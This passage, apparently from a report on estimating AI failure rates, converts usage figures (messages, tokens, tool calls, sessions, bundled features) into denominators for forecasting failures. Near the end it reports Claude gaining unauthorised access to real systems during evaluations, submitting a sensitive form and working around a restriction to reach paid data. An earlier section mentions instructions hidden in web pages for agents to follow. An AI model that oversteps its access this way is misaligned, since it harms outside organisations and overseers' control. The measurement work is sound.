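| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users at the time, the user shares came to roughly 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. We can't add the three groups together because some people show more than one kind of sign.

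To connect the two columns, we need the average number of messages per user:

flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × messages per user

For psychosis or mania, this is (0.01 ÷ 0.07) × 26, or about 3.7 messages a week. For emotional attachment, it is about 5. The published percentages are rounded, so 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The 3.7 could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

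The formula doesn't work for the suicide row. OpenAI's user share covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts more generally. The messages therefore come from more people than the 0.15% of users, and dividing the message share by the user share would overstate how many messages each person sent.

The conversion also shows how strongly the signs cluster in a few people. If each message had an independent 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, someone who sent 26 messages in a week would have a 0.26% chance of sending at least one such message. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%. So we can't turn a per-message rate into a per-user rate by multiplying it by the average number of messages, which here would give a rate nearly four times too high.

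If the shares had stayed the same, 1.2 billion users sending 31 billion messages a week would include 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, who would send 3.1 million messages a week showing those signs. If users instead sent 3 to 6 billion messages a day in total, the weekly number of messages showing those signs would be 2.1 to 4.2 million, and the number of people would not change.

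However, the shares are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. It does not appear to have published newer ones. It also accepted some false alarms to find more of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, false alarms would account for the whole 0.01%. The software probably misses some real cases too, because OpenAI has since noted that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

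To forecast bad answers, we also need to know how often the model responds badly to these messages. OpenAI has not published that rate for real conversations, but it reported that an update to GPT-5 cut undesired responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. If the rate was 10% before the update, it fell to 3.5%, or about 108,000 bad answers among 3.1 million messages. If it was 1%, it fell to 0.35%, or about 11,000.

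OpenAI reported that the new model met the company's standards in 92% of cases on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. We can't apply the remaining 8% to the 3.1 million messages, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Even a representative sample would leave some doubt about the number of failures, because clinicians who judged the same responses agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

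## Counting tokens

Companies that sell models through an API often have no messages to count. Their customers' software sends the requests, and one request may carry a single question or a whole book. These companies therefore usually report use in tokens, which is also the unit they charge for. In English, 1,000 tokens come to about 750 words. The exact number varies slightly between companies because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

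### What a token total contains

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a kettle is in stock. The question takes about 10 tokens. The shop's software adds 1,500 tokens of standing instructions and 500 tokens of product data. The model then writes 400 tokens of reasoning, which the customer doesn't see, and a 40-token answer. The total is 2,450 tokens, and the customer wrote or read only 50 of them.

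Providers count the text that goes into the model as input tokens (2,010 here) and the text it produces as output tokens (440). They usually bill the hidden reasoning as output. Models that handle images, sound and video turn those into tokens too. If a model uses 250 tokens for each second of video, a ten-minute clip adds 150,000 tokens to the input, about as many as a full-length novel.

Repetition can add far more than any of these. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software has to send the earlier conversation again each time. When a user asks a tenth question, the input normally includes the first nine questions and their answers. Agents repeat much more text, because the software usually sends a new request after every tool call, with the record of all the previous steps attached. If the agent starts with C tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds a tokens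 to the record, then

total input over n steps = n × C + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. In this example, the agent starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, 500 of them the model's own output.

| Steps | Different text involved | Tokens the model processes | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,000 | 295,000 | 29,500 |
| 50 | 120,000 | 3.5 million | 69,500 |
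| 100 | 220,000 | 12 million | 119,500 |

An agent that takes 100 steps instead of 50 makes twice as many tool calls, but its model processes more than three times as many tokens.

Providers avoid much of this work by caching, which means storing the result of processing the start of a request and reusing it when the next request begins with the same text. They charge less for cached tokens but still list them in the customer's usage records. Google does not appear to have explained whether its public totals include cached tokens. In the 50-step example, a company could report 3.5 million tokens if it counted the repeated text every time, or about 120,000 if it counted each piece of text once.

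### The published figures

On 28 October 2026 Alphabet announced that its model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, Rijo reports. We can convert this to longer periods:

32 billion × 1,440 minutes = 46 trillion tokens a day

46 trillion × 30.4 days = 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. This assumes that the rate holds day and night. If 32 billion is the weekday rate and traffic halves at weekends, the monthly total is 14% lower, or about 1.2 quadrillion.

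The table converts the main public figures to tokens per day.

| What the figure covers | Published figure | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model APIs | nearly 32 billion a minute | October 2026 | 46 trillion |
| All Google products | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | May 2026 | 105 trillion |
| Google's own developer tools | over 3 trillion a day | June 2026 | 3 trillion |
| OpenAI's API | over 15 billion a minute | spring 2026 | 22 trillion |
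| Microsoft's Foundry | over 500 trillion a year | year to June 2025 | 1.4 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | over 50 trillion a day | December 2025 | 50 trillion |
| China, national total | over 30 trillion a day | June 2025 | 30 trillion |

At its annual developer conference, Google put the total for all its products at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces", up from about 480 trillion a year earlier (Google, *I/O 2026*, 2026). "Surfaces" are the products in which people come across Google's models, such as its office software Workspace and its browser Chrome (Alphabet, 2025).

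Google's API figure for October (1.4 quadrillion tokens a month) and its all-products total for May (3.2 quadrillion) may cover different traffic, and they are from different dates. Overlooking the difference in traffic would suggest that Google's token use had more than halved, while overlooking the difference in dates would suggest that the APIs carry 44% of its tokens. The share can be calculated from two figures Google reported at the May conference, since its APIs were then processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, which is 0.83 quadrillion a month, or 26% of the total. If the share was still 26% in October, Google was processing about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products.

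About three-quarters of Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens did not pass through the APIs it sells to customers, although Fortune (2026) described the total as tokens that customers were consuming. If we multiplied the total for all products by a failure rate per token measured on API traffic, our forecast of API failures would be nearly four times too high.

Google's staff also use a lot of tokens. *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) reports that Google's developer tools had recently reached more than three trillion tokens a day, and the number was doubling every few weeks. That was about 11% of the API volume at the time. Outsiders would probably never hear of failures in this traffic, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

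OpenAI's figure covers its API but not conversations in ChatGPT. It dates from around the time Google was reporting 16 billion tokens a minute, so the two companies' APIs were then about the same size. Comparing OpenAI's spring figure with Google's October figure would make Google's API look twice as large, but only because OpenAI's figure is about half a year older.

The figures for Microsoft and China are too old to serve as denominators for late 2026. Microsoft's covers Foundry, its platform for selling models to businesses. The Chinese national total comes from the government's National Data Administration. ByteDance announced a larger figure half a year later. Use grew quickly in those months, and the company and the government may also count differently. Google's API volume has more than quadrupled in the past year, so these totals may also have grown several-fold.

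Some companies publish the number of large customers instead. According to the investor Tunguz, Microsoft reported in early 2026 that more than 250 customers were on course to process over one trillion tokens each in a year. Such a count gives only a minimum, in this case 250 trillion tokens a year. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gave two thresholds for Google: nearly 500 Cloud customers had each processed more than one trillion tokens in the past year, and more than 2,000 enterprises had each processed over 100 billion. If the smaller group is part of the larger one, the minimum is

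500 × 1 trillion + 1,500 × 0.1 trillion = 650 trillion tokens

Google's APIs handled very roughly 6 quadrillion tokens that year, judging by the rates Google announced during the year, so this minimum is only about a tenth of the total.

The unit of time is easy to get wrong with numbers this large. Tunguz converted the 10 billion tokens a minute that Google reported for the end of 2025 into an annual rate of over 430 trillion, but that is the monthly total. The annual total is about 5.3 quadrillion, so a forecast of annual failures based on Tunguz's figure would be twelve times too low.

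### Whether Google's own products are in the API figure

Commentators disagree about where the 32 billion tokens a minute come from. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, attributes a significant portion to Google running Search and Workspace queries through Gemini, but gives no evidence. The source matters because AI answers in Search fail in different ways from software that customers build on the API.

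Alphabet's descriptions over the past year suggest that the figure excludes Google's own products. The clearest is from April 2026, when Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the volume at more than 16 billion tokens a minute "via direct API use by our customers". In July, Pichai gave about 22 billion and left out the phrase about customers, but he compared the new number directly with the 16 billion and presented it as a sign of demand from developers and enterprise customers. In October, according to the translated transcript in NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), he again introduced the figure as a measure of customers' use of Google's models.

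The growth rate also makes a change of definition in October unlikely. Alphabet reported a 40% rise over the previous quarter, which fits an increase from about 22 billion to nearly 32 billion, allowing for rounding. In May, traffic outside the APIs was nearly three times the traffic through them. If Google had started counting even a third of that other traffic, the API figure would have nearly doubled without any growth in customers' use.

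The term "first-party" may have caused some of the confusion. In Alphabet's phrase "first-party model APIs", it means that the models are Google's own, but a reader could take it to mean that Google is the user. Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the 32 billion does not include those.

The October figure therefore most likely covers customers' use of Google's models through the API and leaves out Search, Workspace and the Gemini app. Alphabet has not ruled out smaller overlaps. For example, it could count its own subsidiaries as customers if they buy access through Google Cloud.

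O'Shei's argument does apply to the all-products total. Google decides how many steps a model takes and how much text it reads to answer a search query, so the company can raise that total by redesigning a product, even if people don't search more.

### From tokens to requests

To calculate most failure rates, we need to know how many requests a model received. We can convert tokens into requests by dividing by the average number of tokens per request. Google does not appear to have published that average for its APIs, so the table shows the results for three assumed averages, based on Google's 46 trillion tokens a day.

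| Average tokens per request | A request of this size | Requests per day | Failures per day at one per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a short question and its answer | 46 billion | 46,000 |
| 10,000 | a question about a long report | 4.6 billion | 4,600 |
| 100,000 | one step of a coding agent, late in a long task | 460 million | 460 |

All three sizes occur in practice, and the number of chances to fail varies a hundredfold between them. ChatGPT probably receives around 4.4 billion messages a day. Depending on the average request length, Google's APIs could be handling ten times that many requests or a tenth as many.

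The number of requests is the total number of tokens divided by the mean tokens per request, which can be far from the length of a typical request. If 90% of requests use 1,000 tokens and 10% use 100,000, the mean is 10,900, so 46 trillion tokens a day correspond to about 4.2 billion requests. Dividing by the typical length of 1,000 tokens would give 46 billion requests, about eleven times too many. The short requests account for only 8% of the tokens.

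Providers could easily report how many requests make up a token total, since they have to log each request to bill for it. Outsiders can narrow the range of plausible request lengths with data from model routers, which pass requests from many applications to many models and can count both requests and tokens. Without such data, forecasting failures from a token total requires assuming a range of request lengths, which will often add more uncertainty to the forecast than the failure rate does.

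Even an exact number of requests would not give us the number of tasks. In the example of the 50-step agent, a person gives one instruction and the software sends 50 requests. A failure that can occur at any step has 50 chances to occur, while a failure such as misunderstanding what the person wanted may have only one.

### When tokens are the right unit

Tokens are a good measure of exposure for failures that can occur anywhere in a text, such as invented quotations or insecure lines of code, because a longer answer has more room for them. At one failure per 100,000 output tokens, the chance of at least one is 0.5% for a 500-token answer and 18% for a 20,000-token report, using the same formula as for a user who receives many answers. A single rate per answer would not show this difference. A rate per output token applies to both lengths, as long as errors are no more common towards the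 end of a long text.

Applying a failure rate per output token requires a count of output tokens, but the public totals combine input and output. If 5% of Google's 46 trillion daily API tokens are output, a rate of one failure per 100,000 output tokens gives 23 million failures a day. If 1% are output, it gives 4.6 million. The study of ChatGPT Enterprise customers recorded each organisation's output tokens separately from input.

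Input tokens can be the better measure when the danger comes from what the model reads. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to follow, and the more outside text an agent reads, the more likely it is to encounter them. But the count should include only text from outside sources, and each page only once. If an agent reads a web page and then takes 40 more steps, the model may process that page 41 times, even though the attacker planted only one set of instructions.

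Token counts also help in estimating computing, electricity and cost. These estimates need separate counts of input, output and cached tokens, because providers usually charge several times as much for output as for new input, and less for cached input than for new input. The cost per token also changes over time. Google reported that it cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% in 2025, so the same number of tokens cost much less to serve at the end of that year than at the beginning.

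A series of totals from one company, using one definition, can show whether use is growing, but it measures only the use the company could supply. Pichai said in July that Google was short of computing capacity, so part of the increase since then may be existing demand that Google could meet only after adding equipment. This does not matter for forecasting failures, because a request that Google never served could not have failed.

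### When tokens mislead

The total number of tokens can grow much faster than the number of decisions that models make. If the number of long requests in the earlier mixture of 90% short and 10% long requests doubles while the number of short ones stays the same, the token total rises by 92%, from 46 trillion to about 88 trillion a day, but the number of requests rises by only 10%. If every request is equally likely to fail, failures also rise by 10%. Someone who assumed that failures grow in line with tokens would expect them to nearly double.

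The change from chat to agents has this effect, and so does any improvement that lets models handle longer inputs. A lawyer who used to paste in one clause of a contract may now attach the whole file and ask the same question. The model then reads a hundred times as many tokens and still gives one answer. The lawyer would have to test both inputs to know whether the longer one makes a wrong answer more or less likely. The model may miss the relevant clause in a long file, but it may also use definitions from elsewhere in the contract.

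Hidden reasoning can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose an older version uses 700 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, and a newer one uses 2,700 before an answer of the same length. Both give one harmful answer in 10,000. The failure rate per output token falls from one in 10 million to one in 30 million, so the newer version looks three times as safe even though the same share of its answers is harmful.

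The distortion can also go the other way. A software company might shorten the record that its coding agent sends with each request, from 100,000 tokens to 50,000, to save money. If the agent takes the same steps and makes the same mistakes, the number of mistakes per million tokens doubles. A manager who tracked that rate would think quality had fallen sharply, and might tell the engineers to undo a harmless change.

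## Counting agent actions and tool calls

An agent can fail each time it acts, but message and token counts don't measure how many actions it takes. The most direct measure is the number of tool calls. Providers and researchers also use several other units, which can give very different counts for the same work.

### Five units for the same work

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page of her website. The agent works for 20 minutes, makes 60 tool calls and stops to ask which currency to test. After she answers, it works for another 10 minutes and makes 30 more calls. She then asks for a shorter confirmation email, which takes the agent 2 minutes and 10 calls.

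| Unit | Count | What can shift the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 100 | how much the agent does in each call |
| Turn | 3 | how often the agent stops to ask |
| Session | 1 | when the product starts a new one |
| Delegated task | 1 or 2 | whether the email is a separate task |
| Hour of running time | 0.53 | the speed of the model and of the tools |

If the agent makes one mistake during the session, its failure rate is one per 100 tool calls, one per three turns, one per session, or nearly two per hour.

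Providers can log tool calls easily, because the model has to write each one out. But calls differ in how much they do, since one may read a file while another runs a script that changes a thousand files. An agent can also hand part of the work to a sub-agent, which makes calls of its own, and a count that leaves those out is too low.

Turns vary widely in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds. In January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

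A failure rate per hour of running time accounts for long turns, but it depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which its Opus 4.6 model writes 2.5 times as fast. An agent that makes the same calls and mistakes in less time has more failures per hour, although the user is no worse off.

Counting delegated tasks requires deciding what a task is. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, used software to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled users on personal plans who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These are shares of users, so they don't give the number of such tasks. The study also found that the opening turn of a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour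 of human work. People seem to hand over the main job at the start and then ask for corrections, so counting every turn as a task would overcount them.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic drew 998,481 tool calls at random from those its models made through the public API, where thousands of customers run their own agents. Claude then classified each call, using the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point:

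- Nearly 50% of the calls were for software engineering. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

If the calls were independent, chance would shift the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points in a sample this large. Labeling errors could matter much more. If Claude mistakenly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points.

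In manual checks, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but sometimes identified a human where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It may still have missed some oversight, because a customer's staff can review an agent's work after it leaves the API.

Some of the calls were probably not real actions. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. A count of irreversible real-world actions should exclude such calls.

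Human involvement also ranged from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If failures are more common in complex tasks, the overall figure of 73% overstates how often a person was involved when something went wrong.

The study doesn't give the total number of tool calls or the fraction that Anthropic sampled, so we can't work out the total from the sample. A random sample of a million calls gives equally good estimates of shares whether the total is a hundred million or a hundred billion, but the number of irreversible actions depends on the total. At 0.8% of calls, there would be 80,000 irreversible actions a day if agents made 10 million calls a day through the API, and 8 million if they made a billion.

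These are shares of calls, and the shares of tasks could be very different. If agents did 1,000 coding tasks of 99 calls each and 1,000 customer-service tasks of one call each, coding would make up 99% of the calls but only half of the tasks. Software engineering could account for much less than half of the tasks people give to agents. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents work with many calls in a row.

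Anthropic could not correct for this because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Each request arrives separately, with its own copy of the record of earlier steps. The customer's software has the information about which requests belong together but does not have to pass it on. A single customer account may carry requests from thousands of people's agents at once. Matching the text of the records does not always work either, because software often shortens long records and sub-agents may start with new ones.

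We can't work out from the 0.8% figure what share of tasks include an irreversible call. If these calls were spread at random, a task of 200 calls would contain 1.6 of them on average, and about 80% of such tasks would contain at least one. If nearly all of them came from agents that only send emails, hardly any coding tasks would contain one.

Anthropic can follow sessions in Claude Code, its own product, from start to finish. New users let the agent act entirely without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had already completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A failure rate measured in sessions where someone approved every action may therefore be too low for experienced users.

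The Claude Code data don't give a total either. In another analysis, Anthropic examined about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The average of 1.7 sessions per person reflects how Anthropic chose the sessions, so it doesn't measure how many each person had. It would be very low for seven months' use of a tool whose users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

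### Codex and ChatGPT

Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own workers. They used different samples for different questions, such as 3% of users to measure growth and 4% to see what kinds of task people outside OpenAI gave to Codex. They estimated the length of tasks from 0.1% of personal accounts, all of which had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

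| Up to 11 June 2026 | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex within 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

A small share of users accounts for much of the use. On business plans, the 17.3% of users who used Codex generated 63.3% of the output tokens through it, and the other 36.7% came from all users' activity in ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore produced about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. On personal plans, the ratio was about 20 or more.

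OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar figure, 64%, for Codex's share of output tokens among enterprise customers in June. OpenAI explains that the share depends both on how often people use Codex and on how much output each task produces. We can't work out the number of tasks or actions from this share.

In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. These figures, from a footnote in the Codex study, are the most useful for estimating actions. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect measure of agency, because a chatbot may look something up during an ordinary conversation and an agent may complete a long task with few tools.

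The 21.9% gives a rough estimate of tool use in ChatGPT. If people send about 4.4 billion messages a day and each message starts one turn, about 960 million turns a day involve a tool. With 3 to 6 billion messages, the range is 660 million to 1.3 billion. The number of tool calls is at least as high, since each of these turns includes one or more. At one failure per 10,000 calls, 960 million calls would produce 96,000 failures a day, though many might be no worse than a failed web search.

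It is unclear whether Codex makes more tool calls than ChatGPT. In late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for research and office tasks, together had a little over 35 million weekly users. If each user had 20 turns a week and 60.3% of those turns used a tool, that would be about 420 million turns with tools, compared with 6.7 billion in ChatGPT. If each of those ChatGPT turns made only one call, the two agents would need an average of 16 calls per turn with tools to match ChatGPT's total. A coding agent could easily exceed that, but OpenAI has not published the average in this study.

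The study also shows why hours of use by people are a poor measure of what agents do, because a user can run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as parallel if their turns ran in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Most people outside OpenAI who ran agents in parallel never had more than two at a time. Inside the company, nearly 28.6% of users had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

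To measure running time, the team added up the agent's active time in each turn, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes, when it was usually waiting for the user. Two agents working side by side for an hour count as two hours. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, employees' agents had recently run for about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

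We can't calculate the total running time from these two figures, because that would require the mean. The measure also leaves out turns that a script starts without a person, so it would be too low for a company that runs agents automatically every night.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* notes that every number in the study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. That is a reason for caution about the measures of success, but the share of turns that use a tool is a simpler count from OpenAI's logs and involves less judgement.

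### How many people use agents

OpenAI's published user counts for its agents changed meaning in the summer of 2026.

| Products counted | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | over 5 million a week | 2 June 2026 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 8 million | mid-July 2026 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | over 35 million a week | end of September 2026 |

The June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). On 9 July the company moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. It then reported a combined count for Codex and ChatGPT Work, which passed six, seven and eight million within days, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The latest figure, from OpenAI's developer conference, appears in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

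The increase from 5 to 35 million reflects both growth and a wider definition. An office worker who had never opened Codex could be counted after trying ChatGPT Work once. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) criticised the July announcements because OpenAI did not say what period "active" covered or what a person had to do to count. The September figure is weekly, but the qualifying action is still unclear. If opening the agent mode is enough, some of the 35 million may not have triggered any tool calls.

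There does not appear to be an official user count for Claude Code. 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put Codex at about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 and under a million in the first quarter, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. That would give Claude Code more than 2.4 million users if Codex had 600,000, or more than about 4 million if Codex had close to a million. The article does not make clear which week the comparison refers to, which matters because Anthropic said Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Either estimate would be far out of date by December.

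Even an exact count of users is a poor guide to the number of actions. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 Codex agents for 30 days with a team of three, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. The agents made 7.6 million requests and processed 603 billion tokens. Each agent made about 2,500 requests per day, or one every 34 seconds, averaging 79,000 tokens per request. A weekly count would include the team as at most three users, although its agents sent about 1.8 million requests a week.

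### From one tool call to a whole task

Suppose that each tool call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, for instance by overwriting a file that the user needs, and that a task takes 200 calls. If the calls fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 = 1.98%, or about 2%

An agent that makes 200 calls per task and succeeds in 99.99% of them has at least one failed call in about one task in 50. Over 100,000 such tasks, it would make 20 million calls, of which about 2,000 would fail, spread over about 1,980 tasks.

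Calls within a task are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the instructions may repeatedly make the same mistake, and some tasks are much harder than others. In the table, the average stays at one failure per 10,000 calls and only the distribution of failures changes.

| How the failures are distributed | Chance of at least one in a task | Tasks affected out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.98% | 1,980 |
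| In 1% of tasks one call in 100 fails, and in the others none do | 0.87% | 870 |
| Each affected task has five failures on average | 0.40% | 400 |
| In an affected task every call fails | 0.01% | 10 |

The expected number of failures is 2,000 in every row, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. The rows differ in how many tasks those failures affect. For a given average rate, the chance that a task goes wrong is almost as high as possible when failures are independent, since it can never exceed 200 × 0.0001, or 2%.

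Clustering can still hurt some customers. In the second row, each hard task has an 87% chance of at least one failure. A company that mostly does such tasks would find the agent nearly unusable, even though the average for all customers looked good.

The result also depends on how testers measured the rate. Suppose they tested each call separately, from a clean start, and found one failure in 10,000. In real use, an agent that has already made a mistake might fail on one in ten later calls, because it builds on the wrong result. The chance of at least one failure is still about 2%. But the first mistake comes halfway through the task on average, with about 100 calls left, so it leads to about ten more failures. The expected number of failures is then about 11 times the number calculated from the separate tests.

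The failure rate per call may also change as a task goes on. If it is 1 in 10,000 for the first 100 calls and 3 in 10,000 for the next 100, the chance of at least one failure over all 200 calls is 3.9%. Testers who ran only 100-call tasks would miss the increase and forecast 2%.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose an agent completes 50 tasks of 200 calls each without a failure. If all 10,000 calls are independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000 calls, and a new task of ten calls should fail at most 0.3% of the time. But if failures come from misreading the instructions at the start, the test contains only 50 trials. The upper limit is then 6% for a task of any length, which is 20 times the 0.3% calculated for the ten-call task.

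Many tasks can also fail for the same reason. If a popular website changes its layout, thousands of agents may fill in the same form wrongly on the same day. An average of 2,000 failures a day could mean nine days with none and a tenth with 20,000. This doesn't change the yearly forecast, but a one-day test could miss the problem.

### Use inside the labs and during evaluations

AI companies run their own agents on a large scale, and user counts reflect almost none of this activity. Even if OpenAI includes its staff in its 35 million users, they would be a tiny fraction of the total, though their agents are far more active than those of typical users.

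OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures its researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost at API prices. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and one in ten more than $7,000 worth. At the pace reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the August figures may be far too low for December.

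Steinberger's bill gives a very rough way to convert dollars into requests. He paid nothing himself, but the usage was worth $1.3 million, or about 17 cents per request. At that price, $600 a day would buy about 3,500 requests. Without the faster, more expensive mode he used, the bill would have been about $300,000, or 4 cents per request, and the same $600 would buy about 15,000. The median researcher's agents may therefore send several thousand requests a day, though the estimate would change with the model, its price and the length of the requests.

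Agents often work without a user during evaluations. Companies test a model on thousands of tasks in prepared environments, and training can involve many more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, each a record of a single run, from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from other evaluations, training environments and sub-agents.

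The failure rate depends heavily on which of these totals we use:

| Transcripts searched | Runs with unauthorised access | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. The larger set contains many runs that had no internet connection, but the rate of unauthorised access should count only runs that could fail this way. The 141,000 transcripts come closer to that group but don't include all of it, since the seventh run was in a set that Anthropic found later. In the larger search, 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. These signs don't prove that a connection existed, so the number of runs at risk was probably lower. Seven failures in 9.2 million is a rate of one in 1.3 million, which is therefore probably too low.

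The runs were also not independent. Four of the seven were repeats of the same evaluation and attacked the same target. Counting those four as one incident gives four failures instead of seven, which lowers the rate by almost half.

Transcripts also vary in length. Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but a transcript can also record a short task by a sub-agent. If long runs give a model more chances to fail, a rate per transcript will be too low for long runs and too high for short ones. To allow a comparison by length, Anthropic would need to publish the running time or the number of tool calls in all the transcripts.

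Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a milder group of failures, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Dividing these cases by the 481 million transcripts would be valid only if the two searches covered the same runs. The cases also include internal use, where a staff member may have given the agent its task, so their denominator would have to combine that work with the evaluations.

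## AI built into search, operating systems and office software

People choose to use a chatbot or an agent, but many more come across AI inside products they opened for another reason, such as a search engine, a phone or an email program. Someone who searches Google for a train strike may get an AI-written summary without asking for one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that many people may not realise a machine wrote it. Google can count these people as users even if they never return to the summary.

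### Four counts for a bundled feature

For a feature that comes as part of a larger product, we need to keep four numbers apart:

- People with access are those whose account, device or licence includes the feature.
- People shown an output had at least one piece of AI output on their screen during the period.
- Outputs shown is the number of times the feature put an output in front of somebody.
- Outputs acted on is the number of those outputs that changed what a person did or believed.

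Companies' claims about "reach" can refer to the people who have a feature or the people who see its output. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff switches on a feature that writes a summary above every long email. In one week, 600 people see a total of 6,000 summaries, and in 900 cases they reply without reading the email. If one summary in 100 is wrong, people would see about 60 wrong summaries and act on about 9, assuming that they trust wrong summaries as readily as correct ones. The supplier could truthfully announce 1,000 users, but nobody could work out from that figure how many wrong summaries people saw or acted on.

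### What the companies have published

Google's AI Overviews are Gemini-written summaries that Google places above some search results. They had "over 2.5 billion monthly active users" in May 2026, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). An "active" user may have done nothing except search. Google decides which searches get a summary, so it could add millions of active users by showing summaries more often.

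AI Mode is a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot. Pichai said in July that it had passed one billion monthly users, and that Google had joined it with AI Overviews into "one seamless Search experience". A person who types a follow-up question under an AI Overviews summary may therefore count as a user of both. Pichai (2025) gave the last daily figure, over 75 million users in October 2025, which is too old to compare with the monthly one. Search Engine Journal reports that, in data from the analytics firm Datos, AI Mode accounted for 0.13% of visits in the United States and 0.29% in the EU and UK. Google's and Datos's figures can both be right if most of the billion people use AI Mode a few times a month.

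Other figures count devices or licences. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai gave the number of phones and tablets that support Circle to Search, which lets people search for something on the screen by drawing around it. He also gave the number of paid seats (licences for one person each) for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product. In January 2026, Microsoft reported the number of seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook.

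| Feature | Published figure | Date | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion monthly active users | May 2026 | people shown an output |
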